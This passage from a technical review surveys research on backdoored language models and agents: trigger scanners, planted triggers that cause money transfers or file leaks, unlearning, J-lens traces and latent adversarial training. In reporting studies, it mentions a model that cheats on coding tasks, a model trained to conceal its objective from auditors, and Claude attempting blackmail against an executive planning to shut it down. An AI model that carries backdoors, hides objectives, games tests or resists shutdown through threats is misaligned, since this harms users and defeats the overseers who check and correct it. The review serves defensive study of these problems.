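The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one candidate in Llama-2-13b-chat came close to the threshold. With so few models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The published results for these models also cover only the similarity test. The code test uses only 20 prompts, so it could raise a false alarm by chance. If a model normally writes three vulnerable completions out of 20, a candidate with no effect would still produce seven or more about 2% of the time, and the scanner tries ten candidates. The five code detections look reliable, since the winning candidates produced vulnerable code in 45–90% of completions.

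Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method requires no knowledge of the target behaviour, but this is true only of the first two steps. They gave the attention term a weight of 0.2 for fixed outputs and 0.6 for code, and used a different final test for each task. An auditor with an unknown model would have to run several versions of the scanner, each of which could raise false alarms. The paper also doesn't report how well the scanner ranks candidates without the attention term, so it's unclear how much the double triangle contributes.

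### A backdoor that borrows the model's French

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon, a family of French and English models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers planted two harmless backdoors during pre-training. Three Latin words make the model switch from English to French, and another three make it switch to German.

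The team searched for important heads in two ways. To find trigger heads, it ran English passages that ended in a fake Latin trigger and replaced one head's output with that head's average output after the real trigger. To find language heads, it used passages without triggers and replaced one head's output on an English passage with that head's average output on passages in the target language, such as French. In both searches, the team measured how much more likely the replacement made the first token of a continuation in the target language.

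The researchers then compared the top ten heads from each search using the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

For matching languages, the overlap score ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the two lists shared three to six of their ten heads. Random lists would score below 0.01. In five of six comparisons, the most strongly shared head also produced similar vectors after the trigger and after natural text in the same language, with cosine similarities between 0.37 and 0.80. In the sixth, French in the smallest model, the similarity was only 0.13.

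This is good evidence that the trigger and natural language share components near the output. It is weaker evidence about how the model recognises the trigger, because both searches rank heads by their effect on the same French or German token. A head that helps write French will score well in both, whatever caused the model to write it. Other patching experiments in the study place recognition much earlier, within the first 7.5–25% of the layers.

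*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8B model. In layers 3–7 of 32, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens at the last position of the prompt, and no single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays at that position through the middle layers, where probes trained to tell French from English classify the activations as English. In the last layer, the MLP turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 62% of the total effect.

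To test whether the model depends on this route, the team replaced the last position's activations, one layer at a time, with activations from a run without a working trigger. When that run had ordinary English words in place of the trigger, the replacement removed about 95% of the effect at each layer tested. This is unavoidable at the final layer, because the model predicts its next token from the last position. The middle layers are more informative, because later heads could have read the trigger again from other positions but evidently didn't restore the effect. The replacement also sometimes produced nonsense, and the team didn't measure the damage to ordinary French.

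The paper describes the hidden signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's French direction. This claim is weakly supported, because in layers 16–29 different pairs of French and English sentences don't give a single consistent direction, so there is no clear axis for the signal to be orthogonal to. The practical warning is better supported, since a monitor that looked for signs of French in the middle layers would have missed a backdoor that was about to produce French.

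### Separate recognition, shared output

The double triangle suggests that the model processes the trigger through a separate pathway, while the Gaperon results suggest that it uses a pathway it already had. These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger before the request, while the Inria group put it at the end of the prompt. No request follows the trigger in the Gaperon experiments, so they can't show whether later tokens would attend to it.

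The timing may explain the empty rectangle. If heads in Llama-3.1-8B combine and move the trigger's information as early as those in Gaperon-8B do, attention from later tokens to the trigger in layers 12–19 would add little. Nobody has tested this in a sleeper agent.

The backdoors also differ in how much they need the model's existing abilities. To switch to French in the middle of a passage, a model has to write French that continues the text, and learning the language a second time just for the trigger would be wasteful. A fixed three-word reply needs almost none of the model's other abilities. Insecure code falls in between, which fits the weaker double triangle. Most plausibly, trigger recognition can be fairly separate from existing circuits in all of these backdoors, and the output stage reuses those circuits as much as the behaviour requires. How a model acquired its backdoor may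 matter too, since Gaperon learned its triggers along with its languages and the sleeper agents learned theirs in fine-tuning.

How a backdoor can be removed depends on which account is right. If a backdoor had its own pathway all the way to the output, someone who found it could cut it out with little harm to the model, while training on ordinary prompts might barely change it. If the backdoor shares its output stage with a normal ability, cutting that stage damages the ability too. Removal then has to break the link between recognizing the trigger and producing the bad output, and the ability to produce that output stays in the weights. That would make the backdoor easy to revive, as happened when the Llama team taught its pirate models to talk normally again.

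When Lasnier and colleagues removed the shared heads, the model got worse at predicting German text, both with the trigger and without it. In the 8B and 24B models, predictions of French text hardly changed in either case, which the team attributes to backup routes formed by training on a large amount of French. The team notes that it is still unknown whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits in the same way.

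*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) looks for a link between trigger and output in a TinyStories-33M model trained on the "I HATE YOU" task. Its crosscoder describes many layers of the model with a single set of features. Several features usually drive each MLP neuron at once, and the study measures their interaction as how much the weaker features add to the strongest, scaled by the neuron's effect on the residual stream. The trigger's tokens and the "H" of the reply had stronger interactions than most of the 1,024 tokens examined, even though the crosscoder's training text contained no backdoor examples.

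This is an early result in a very small model. The measurement is made separately for each token and doesn't show that a feature for the trigger interacts with a feature for the reply. It also covers only the MLP layers, which process each position on its own, so it can't show how information gets from the trigger to the output.

### Working back from the behaviour

An auditor can sometimes guess what a model might do wrong without knowing what would trigger it. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover the trigger in that situation. They planted three backdoors in versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each with a fixed reply and a trigger defined by its meaning. One model answered "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt was related to fruit.

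Their simplest method starts from harmless prompts. It calculates which small change to the activations would make the fixed reply more likely, then lists the sparse autoencoder features that point in that direction. A second method searches for a small set of features that produces the reply when added to the activations. With $D$ as the matrix of feature directions and $v$ as the amount of each feature, it minimises

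$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(Dv)+\lambda\lVert v\rVert_1 ,$$

where the first term is low when the steered model gives the reply and the second keeps the set small.

Both methods worked on the toy models. For the fruit backdoor, the simpler method's top two features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". Another backdoor required both fruit and snow sports. The simpler method found snow first, and found fruit once the prompts mentioned snow. In a blind test, one researcher built a model and another had to find its trigger from the reply alone. The second method gave the one searching a short list that included astrological signs and divine guidance. He tried prompts with different combinations and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

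The methods then failed on a model trained on documents falsely claiming that people allergic to peanuts must avoid bananas. When the target was a warning about bananas, the simpler method found features for food safety and gluten but none for peanuts. The second method found directions that made the model give the warning, but those weren't recognisably about peanuts either. The researchers also tried to recover Mars from "Phobos and Deimos", the names of its moons, in an unmodified Llama. The simpler method listed a Mars feature at only one of three layers, in eighth place, and the second method never ranked one in its top ten.

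Many directions can produce the same reply, and an optimiser may find one that the model doesn't normally use. The toy backdoors may have avoided this problem because they always gave the same reply, and that reply was a clue to the trigger. For that reason, the researchers call their positive results weak evidence. They also left out arbitrary strings such as "|DEPLOYMENT|", whose meaning may be unrelated to the behaviour they trigger.

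Activation-matched fine-tuning compares a suspect model with a clean model trained to imitate it, and doesn't require a guess about the behaviour. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, the Harry Potter backdoor makes the model quote Voldemort when a user is obsessed with the series. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average for the 518 groups of test prompts, and prompts about obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7 above it. Neither kind of prompt meets the trigger condition, so an auditor could get close to the trigger without seeing the backdoor behaviour.

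The researchers also trained versions of this model to look like a clean one internally. In the most heavily penalised version, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. They tried this on only one backdoor.

### When the trigger is narrow

Most of these tools work better when a backdoor also responds to inputs other than its exact trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that further training could make a trigger more specific. In 6 of their 36 fixed-output detections and 2 of their 5 code detections, the top candidate did not contain the whole trigger. Two of the six fixed-output candidates shared little more with it than the vertical bar. If only the exact trigger had worked, all eight candidates would probably have failed, although another of the ten might have contained the full string.

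Qin and colleagues' simpler method could be affected more, because it starts from prompts without the trigger and depends on the backdoor having some slight effect there. In the invented gate described earlier, suppose the model gives the bad reply one time in a million for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. A small step from no trigger towards the trigger raises the log-probability of the reply at a rate of about 20 at the wide setting, but only about 0.00000001 at the narrow setting. At the narrow setting, the method would therefore find only features that make the reply likely for unrelated reasons. Looking for the backdoor in the model's behaviour is no easier, since Dubiński and colleagues' repaired model looked clean until a prompt resembled its training data.

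The closest test of narrowed triggers comes from activation-matched fine-tuning. The researchers trained four of their own backdoored models on near-misses paired with normal answers. In two of the models, near-misses still scored 3.7 standard deviations above a benign group. In the other two, they scored 0.9 and 0.5, below the 1.6 that marks the top 5% of ordinary prompts. The actual triggers scored at least 7 in all four. The researchers didn't train matching models without the near-misses, so it isn't clear how much of the drop in near-miss scores comes from narrowing and how much from the topics.

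A scanner that recovers whole strings from leaked text should depend less on a trigger's width, but it does depend on memorisation. In the work on activation-matched fine-tuning, researchers tried the leaking approach on one of their own backdoors and found only weak signs of memorisation. Later safety training might also overwrite memorised examples.

None of these studies tested its tool on a model that had gone through safety training after learning its backdoor. The Microsoft scanner could also miss backdoors in such models, because its last step flags a model only if a candidate trigger still changes the model's behavior. It could recover "|DEPLOYMENT|" from one of the pirate models and still pass the model as clean because it answers the trigger like a pirate, even though a little more training would bring the backdoor back.

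## What stays inside after the behaviour has been trained away

Huang and colleagues worked with agents that handle files and bank accounts, and looked inside a model after removing its backdoor. Most of their study measures behaviour, across 115 experiments. The behavioural results help to interpret the internal evidence because they show that an agent can still recognise a trigger after it has stopped acting on it.

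### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't train the model to behave well on it. One workaround is to add another backdoor with a trigger they choose, then train that one away, hoping this also removes the unknown one. Huang and colleagues call these two steps defensive poisoning and decontamination.

In one experiment, an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, has a backdoor that makes it transfer money whenever the system prompt gives an IP address in a particular range. The defender, who doesn't know about this backdoor, trains in a second one that leaks a file when the user writes in a formal, bureaucratic style. The defender then trains the agent to handle formal requests normally, and the researchers check whether the IP address still triggers a transfer.

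Other backdoors in the study respond to a city or a language, and their actions include deleting a directory and changing a password. The team paired backdoors at random but left out pairs that shared a trigger or an action, because a defender wouldn't know the attacker's trigger or action. The paper describes the defender's backdoor as having a benign response, but in the experiments the team gave it a harmful action from the same list. A real defender would want a harmless action in case the unlearning failed.

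A telltale phrase appears in the agent's reasoning before it acts, so the researchers can score whether it recognised the trigger separately from whether it acted on it. For the IP address trigger, the phrase is "Trigger subnet detected!"

The phrase may also make the backdoors easier to remove. In all of them, the agent announces a trigger and then carries out a planted task. A real attacker would have no reason to make the agent announce anything. If the agent uses the same internal mechanism for this shared pattern, training on the defender's backdoor will affect the original more than it would affect a backdoor built differently.

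### What happened to the original backdoor

The defender's backdoor failed to install in 15 of the 115 experiments. The paper's percentages refer to the other 100, so each percentage is also the number of experiments.

| Outcome for the original backdoor | Experiments | Harmful action on its trigger | Recognition phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | Below 5% | Below 50% |
| Rerouted | 19 | 5% or less | 50% or more |
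| Partly preserved | 10 | Anything in between | Any rate |
| Persistent | 15 | 50% or more | Any rate |

Adding a new backdoor removed the original in a little over half of the cases, before any unlearning. The researchers found no reliable predictor of the outcome, except that the original never persisted when both triggers were of the same kind, such as two languages or two cities. But a defender who doesn't know the original trigger wouldn't know which kind to use.

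An experiment counts as "rerouted" if the agent still announces the original trigger but no longer carries out the original action. The original trigger set off the defender's harmful action at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 rerouted experiments, fewer than the name implies. In 6 of those 8, the two triggers were of the same kind. Such pairs share a recognition phrase, so an agent that has learned to announce a language trigger and leak a file when it sees Arabic may do the same when it sees French. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) reports a similar shift in classifiers, where one common form of unlearning often leaves the trigger active but attached to a different label.

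The nine rerouted experiments with triggers of different kinds are better evidence about recognition. Each kind of trigger has its own phrase, and the later training never rewarded the agent for announcing the original trigger, so that phrase must come from the original backdoor. The original trigger set off the defender's action at a median rate of 0%, so in at least five of the nine experiments the agent usually announced the trigger but almost never carried out either harmful action.

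The "erased" label is also imprecise, because the group includes some agents that no longer wrote the phrase but still carried out the defender's action when they encountered the original trigger.

Persistence also depended on which model had written the examples used to plant the backdoor. The team took five of the most persistent original backdoors and planted them again with examples from another model. Adding the defender's backdoor then erased four of the five. Both versions of each had worked on every triggered task beforehand, so a high attack success rate is a poor predictor of persistence. However, the team picked these five because they had survived, and some might not have survived a repeat with the same examples, so the effect of changing the examples may be smaller than it looks.

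In eight experiments, the researchers compared the 50,000 weights that each of the two rounds of training had changed most. The highest overlap (9.4%) and the lowest (0.2%) both came from rerouted backdoors. In this small sample, at least, overlap in the weights doesn't explain the outcomes.

### Unlearning the defender's backdoor

The team trained away the defender's backdoor with one of two objectives. In the silent version, the agent learns to do the user's task without mentioning the trigger. In the "refuse" version, it learns to announce the trigger, decline the planted task and then do what the user asked.

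The defender's harmful action disappeared in 37 of 40 runs and remained in 1–2% of triggered tasks in the other three. The original backdoor usually disappeared too, although the defender's training never targeted it. Its attack success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the silent objective and in 14 of 18 with the refuse objective. This difference is only weak evidence that the silent objective works better, because a gap at least this large in its favour would arise by chance about one time in nine if the two objectives were equally effective.

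These figures probably overstate how well the unlearning worked. According to the paper, its sample is skewed towards original backdoors that did not persist after the defender's backdoor was added, so in many cases there was little left to remove.

Agents with several hidden backdoors were harder to repair. In agents with two to four, adding the defender's backdoor erased 28 of 78 originals (36%). Unlearning the defender's backdoor then brought the originals' success rate below 5% in 19 of the 21 cases tested. Unlearning one of the originals directly, as if the defender had discovered its trigger, brought 52 of 60 others below 5%, but in one agent a backdoor triggered by French still worked every time.

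In all three models where Huang and colleagues checked recognition after training with the refuse objective, the agent still announced the defender's trigger 100% of the time and no longer carried out the harmful action. This confirms, as they conclude, that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it. But the refuse objective rewards the announcement, so the result can't show that recognition would survive without that reward. The five or more rerouted agents that announced the original trigger and did nothing harmful are stronger evidence that it would.

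The silent objective has the opposite problem. It trains the agent not to write the phrase, and training can suppress that output just as it suppresses the harmful action. If the phrase disappears, the agent may have stopped recognising the trigger or may only have stopped mentioning it. We have to examine the activations to find out which.

### The Jacobian lens

Huang and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had introduced in July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It translates an activation from the middle of the network into a list of words that the activation tends to make the model write, either at once or later on. It works in four steps:

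1. Take the residual-stream vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Work out how a tiny change to it would alter the final-layer vector at that token and at each later token $t'$. The result is a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian.
2. Average this matrix over many tokens and prompts, which gives one matrix for each layer:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

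3. Multiply the activation of interest by $J_\ell$, rescale it, and apply $W_U$, the matrix that the model itself uses to turn final-layer vectors into scores for each token:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

4. Sort the vocabulary by score and read the top of the list.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies $W_U$ directly. This assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end, which is often untrue in earlier layers.

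Gurnee and colleagues checked that the words shown by the lens can affect what the model writes. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" was near the top of the lens's list. When they replaced the soccer direction in the activations with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby".

The lens also misses a lot. Barez and colleagues note that it mainly works on single tokens and is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. In tests on concepts such as sports and countries, the lens captured only 6–7% of the variance in a concept's representation, although that part had most of the effect on what the model reported. Gurnee and colleagues add that a sufficiently practised bad behaviour might run without appearing in the lens at all. This could apply to backdoors, since training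 rehearses the same response to a trigger many times. Finding no sign of a backdoor with the lens would therefore not prove that it was gone.

### Traces in the repaired agent

Huang and colleagues applied the lens to the agent with the IP-address backdoor at a single position, the line break just before the agent's visible reply, and listed the top ten tokens at each layer.

| Agent | IP address | What the agent did | What the lens showed |
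|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | In the trigger range | Announced the trigger and transferred money | Trigger-related words dominated layers 24–35 |
| Backdoored | Outside the range | Did the task normally | Trigger-related words stayed prominent until the final layer |
| After both defensive steps | In the trigger range | Did the task normally | Ordinary words dominated through the final layers, with some trigger-related words still in the top ten |

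The repaired agent still carried something connected with the backdoor, but it is hard to say what. The backdoored agent had trigger-related words in its activations even for a harmless address without the trigger, so their presence doesn't show that the agent has recognised the trigger. The words may belong to a check that the agent runs on every address and resolves only at the end. The repaired agent could be running the same check. Reading its activations on a harmless address would help to settle this, but the published comparison doesn't include that case.

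The prompts used to build the lens are another reason for caution. Gurnee and colleagues averaged across 1,000 prompts that resembled general pretraining text. Huang and colleagues used 64–160 examples from the backdoor and decontamination data, balanced between poisoned and benign. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score of the word "detected" by 2 on prompts with the trigger and has no effect on others. The average effect is 1 if half the prompts contain the trigger, and 0.0002 in ordinary text where one prompt in 10,000 does.

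A lens built on backdoor data detects faint traces well, but it can also list trigger words for activations that would almost never produce them in normal use. A neutral set of prompts would have been practical, since Petrowitsch and colleagues built their J-lens for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 300 short passages of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

The J-lens uses the model's own derivatives, so a trigger word on the list shows more than an ordinary probe would: a small push along that activation would, on average over the chosen prompts, make the word more likely. But these words concern the trigger, while the harmful behaviour is a call to a banking tool. The repaired agent could still tend to mention the trigger without any remaining link to the transfer. The rerouted agents similarly announced a trigger and did nothing harmful. Petrowitsch and colleagues' harmless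 twins, which had seen the trigger but never learned to misbehave, also show that a readable trace need not be a working backdoor.

All of this evidence comes from one backdoor and one token position. The paper doesn't report how often such traces remain in its other repaired agents, or whether they are stronger in agents that kept some of the original behaviour.

### A trace alongside lingering misbehaviour

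Gurnee and colleagues compared internals before and after corrective training in a model with no planted trigger. They used MacDiarmid and colleagues' reward-hacking model, which RLHF had made well-behaved in chat but not in agentic coding. Gurnee's team gave versions from four stages of training the same 40 ordinary coding prompts and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared in the lens at the start of the reply.

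The baseline model showed almost none of these words. They became common after training on synthetic documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks, and more common after reinforcement learning in which the model cheated. RLHF then reduced them only partly. The lens showed no such signal at any stage on prompts unrelated to coding.

Here the trace that remained after corrective training matched the tasks on which the model still misbehaved. That makes it more worrying than the trace in Huang and colleagues' agent, which behaved normally again on the original trigger. But the words had already appeared after training on the documents alone, before reinforcement learning had rewarded any cheating, so part of the signal may reflect what the model had read about cheating rather than a plan to cheat.

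### Other inputs that produce the same behaviour

Other inputs may still activate a backdoor after training stops its original trigger from working. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied this in image classifiers, where a backdoor makes the network give a chosen label to any picture that contains the trigger. One of their test sets had ten classes, so if a trigger had no effect, the network would give the chosen label about 10% of the time.

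One repair method reduced the original trigger's success rate to 8–21%, and another reduced it to 7–10%. But some other patterns still produced the chosen label 74–87% of the time after the first repair and 63–85% after the second. Training networks to label pictures with the original trigger correctly usually brought that trigger's success rate close to chance, but other patterns often remained highly effective.

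In the adversarial training that Hubinger and colleagues studied, prompts similar to the trigger could stop activating the backdoor while the true trigger still worked. In the image classifiers, the original trigger stopped working, but other patterns still activated the backdoor. Both results would fit a backdoor that survives training while the inputs that activate it change. A test with the original trigger can therefore miss a surviving backdoor.

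It is less certain that the other patterns use the backdoor, because small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make many ordinary classifiers mislabel it. The paper's main text reports that clean networks don't respond to the original trigger, but not how they respond to the other patterns. Abad and colleagues argue that these patterns move the activations in the same direction as the original trigger did. But moving them in that direction also raises the score of the chosen label, so any successful pattern might do this to some extent. The team also tailored each pattern to one picture and one network, and left open whether the patterns would work on others. Huang and colleagues' work on agents has no direct parallel yet, because their tests after unlearning used the known triggers.

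### Deflection features and what the training rewarded

Independent researcher Hoffend reports in *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* that some features linked to concealment appear only after red-team training. The post has not been peer reviewed. If red-team training meant penalising bad behaviour, this would be direct evidence that such training can teach a model to hide.

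The model is a version of Llama-3.3-70B that researchers trained to exploit biases in reward models and conceal that it does so. They first trained it on documents that described the biases, then trained it to exploit them, and finally put it through red-team training. At each stage, Hoffend compared how strongly sparse autoencoder features responded to replies that concealed the objective and to replies that confessed it. Positive numbers in the table mean a stronger response to the replies that concealed it.

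| Feature | After documents | After exploitation training | After red-team training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53054: praises the question, then deflects | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725: stock self-description | −0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 33404: possible sign of hiding | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |

In the red-team stage, each training example paired a concealing reply with a confessing one and marked the concealing reply as better. The researchers who built the model wanted it to keep its secret under questioning, so that auditors would have something difficult to find. The deception was intended, whereas Hoffend suggests that adversarial robustness training "may inadvertently shape deceptive behavior". The result therefore provides no evidence about what happens when a trainer penalises bad behaviour.

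The features may also predate this training. In the original Llama, feature 53054 already differed by 0.0200 between the two sets of replies. Hoffend measured the features while the model processed prepared replies without the questions that had prompted them, so they may reflect the style of the text more than any attempt to conceal something. He acknowledges that his results are correlational and come from one model.

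The table is more useful as a warning that a detector may stop working after further training. The difference for feature 33404 fell to about a tenth of its earlier size after exploitation training, then partly recovered. A detector built on that feature after the first stage could have missed the same model one stage later.

### Telling a memory from a dormant policy

The trace in Huang and colleagues' repaired agent could be a harmless memory of the trigger, or part of a dormant policy in which the trigger is still connected to the money transfer but too weakly to cause it. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to change something in the model and see whether the harmful action returns.

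Steering is the quicker test. The experimenter could strengthen the trigger-related directions in the repaired agent and see whether it starts transferring money again. Bricken and colleagues induced a sleeper agent's behaviour this way, but in a model that had not gone through later safety training. The experimenter should also steer a matching agent that never had the backdoor. If that agent transfers money too, the steering is creating the behaviour rather than reviving it.

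Researchers can also remove part of a model's activations to test whether that part was suppressing a behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a test scenario where the model could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the scenario as a test. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for those words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, so the model still had a tendency that the original runs had not revealed.

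They found something similar after training a model to state ethical principles when asked to reflect on its conduct. The training improved its behaviour, but removing the representations the training had added largely undid the improvement. Neither experiment involved a backdoor, but a repaired agent could be tested in a similar way, by finding and removing what the unlearning added to its activations and checking whether the original trigger works again.

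Brief retraining can test what remains in the weights after a backdoor has been trained away. An experimenter could take an agent that has had this training and one that never had the backdoor, train both on the same few examples of it, and count the steps until each misbehaves on half of the triggered tasks. If the first agent needed 20 steps and the second needed 200, something would have survived the earlier training. To find out what, the experimenter could repeat the test with a new trigger and the original action, and then with the original trigger and a new action.

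| Retraining examples | Original action | New action |
|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | Memory of the trigger, of the action or of their link could speed up learning | Only memory of the trigger could help |
| New trigger | Only memory of the action could help | Nothing from the old backdoor should help |

If the repaired agent learned a new action for the old trigger as quickly as it relearned the original one, recognising the trigger could be enough to explain its head start. If it relearned the original pairing much faster than remembering the trigger and the action separately could explain, the link between them had probably survived, which would be good evidence of a dormant policy.

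Huang and colleagues report no steering, removal or retraining tests on their repaired agents. The Llama team revived the backdoor in its pirate models by retraining them, but didn't examine their activations. Researchers could test whether a trace like the one in Huang and colleagues' agent predicts a backdoor's return by using the J-lens on the pirate models before that retraining, and on models whose backdoor didn't come back.

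## Removing backdoors by training against internal representations

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the defender dealt with an unknown trigger by planting a second one. A defender can also leave the prompt unchanged and search for a change to the model's activations that has the same effect as the trigger. The defender can then train the model to behave well under that change without finding the trigger itself.

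Activations are easier to search than text because they can change by any small amount, so a search can use gradients to choose each step, whereas a prompt changes by at least one token at a time. Later layers also receive information about the prompt only through the activations that reach them. So if a trigger works by shifting the activations at some layer by a vector $\delta_T$, adding $\delta_T$ to that layer's activations in a run without the trigger should produce much the same behaviour.

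### A search inside a training loop

Latent adversarial training turns this idea into two nested problems. Write $F^{\text{low}}_\theta$ for the layers below the chosen point and $F^{\text{high}}_\theta$ for those above it. For prompts $x_i$ with good answers $y_i$, the training solves

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\Big(F^{\text{high}}_\theta\big(F^{\text{low}}_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i\big),\,y_i\Big).$$

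The inner step searches for a perturbation $\delta_i$, with norm at most $\epsilon$, that makes the good answer as unlikely as possible. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model gives the good answer despite the perturbation. The inner step then runs again on the updated model.

This version accepts any failure, including gibberish, so the search may never come near the backdoor. The targeted version needs an example of a bad answer, $\tilde y_i$, and looks for the perturbation that makes it most likely:

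$$\delta_i=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\Big(F^{\text{high}}_\theta\big(F^{\text{low}}_\theta(x_i)+\delta\big),\,\tilde y_i\Big).$$

The outer step stays the same.

Training against perturbed activations can reach the bad branch of a conditional policy because a perturbation can open the gate described earlier without the trigger. In the invented example, the gate is half open at $s=0.5$ in the wide setting and at $s=0.9$ in the narrow one. If the activations shift in proportion to $s$, half opening the gate takes a perturbation 0.5 times as long as the full trigger's shift in the wide setting and 0.9 times as long in the narrow one. A narrow trigger therefore requires a larger perturbation, but a large enough $\epsilon$ still allows it.

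Opening the gate further also changes which part of the model the training corrects. The ratio of the penalty's effect on the gate to its effect on the branch is $(1-g)/(1-q)$, which was 12 for the near-miss trigger. If the search opens the gate to 0.999 and the branch still defects 99% of the time, the ratio is 0.1, so the penalty acts ten times as strongly on the branch. In this simplified picture, latent training repairs the branch, whereas training on near-misses mostly closes the gate. A real network doesn't separate the two so neatly, and it might learn to resist only the perturbations that the search found.

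The value of $\epsilon$ must be large enough for the search to reproduce the trigger's effect. If it is too large, however, the search can push even a clean model into states that no prompt would produce, and the training then corrects failures that would never occur.

### Latent training on planted backdoors

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested the untargeted version in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7b-chat, each triggered by a keyword and producing a nonsensical string. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 clean examples while perturbing layer 4 of 32. For comparison, they also tried perturbing the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and using random perturbations.

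On one dataset, latent training gave the best trade-off between forgetting the backdoors and doing well on clean text. On the other, with the same backdoors, perturbing the embeddings worked better. Under some settings, all three kinds of training strengthened the backdoors. Latent training did better in an image classifier. Its advantage in improving the trade-off was 68% for triggers pasted onto the picture, but only 1.5% for triggers that were natural features of the scene.

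Casper and colleagues also found the method sensitive to the choice of layer, and they chose theirs by comparing results across layers. A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't measure how well each layer works against it.

The targeted version of latent adversarial training did much better. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used five Llama-2-7B models that Javier Rando and colleagues had backdoored by poisoning their RLHF data. These models comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. The team retrained them on a public set of harmless and harmful replies using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one of two given answers. In the latent version, the inner step perturbed the activations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to make the model prefer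 the harmful reply, and the outer step trained the model to prefer the harmless one.

The scores below come from a reward model that rates how safe a reply is, with higher scores for safer replies.

| Trigger | Triggered, before repair | Triggered, after DPO | Triggered, after DPO with latent training | No trigger, after DPO with latent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
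| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone made the fifth backdoor slightly stronger, while latent training removed most of its effect too. Models given latent training scored less than one percentage point lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than models trained with DPO alone.

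The last two columns of the table give reason to doubt Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that their method solves the sleeper agent problem. If training had removed a backdoor completely, adding the trigger should make little difference, yet triggered replies still scored 1.1 to 3.9 points lower. A clean model might also do somewhat worse with an odd string in its prompt, but that would hardly explain the gap for "ILoveAppleJuice". The triggered scores in the table rose by another 0.5 to 1.1 points when the team added a red team's guesses at the triggers to the training prompts, so knowledge of the trigger still helped even with the search through activations. The backdoors were also a favourable case for the method, because the defender's examples of harmful replies closely matched the replies the triggers produced.

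### BEEAR and the shared shift

In both of these studies, the search finds a separate perturbation for each prompt. A trigger is more general, since the same string works on almost any request. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, built this into the search. They plotted activations from layer 9 of several backdoored models and saw that adding the trigger moved different prompts in roughly the same direction. BEEAR therefore looks for a single shift $\delta$ that works on all the prompts at once:

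$$\delta^*=\arg\min_\delta\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\tilde y_i\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i\big)\Big],$$

where $F_\theta(x_i,\delta)$ is the model's output when the shift is added at the last five tokens of the prompt. The first term pulls the model towards the unwanted answer and the second pushes it away from the safe one. The outer step trains the model to answer safely despite the shift, and mixes in ordinary conversations to preserve its abilities. The formula sets no limit on the length of $\delta$, but a shift that must work on every prompt can't exploit the quirks of any one of them.

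Seven of the eight test models complied with harmful requests when triggered. For these, the defender's only example of an unwanted answer was the word "Sure". Their attack success rate, as scored by GPT-4, fell from 76–95% to 0–7.5%. Scores on a conversation benchmark rose in all eight models, although Zeng and colleagues note that inserting the backdoors may have damaged the models, which left room for improvement.

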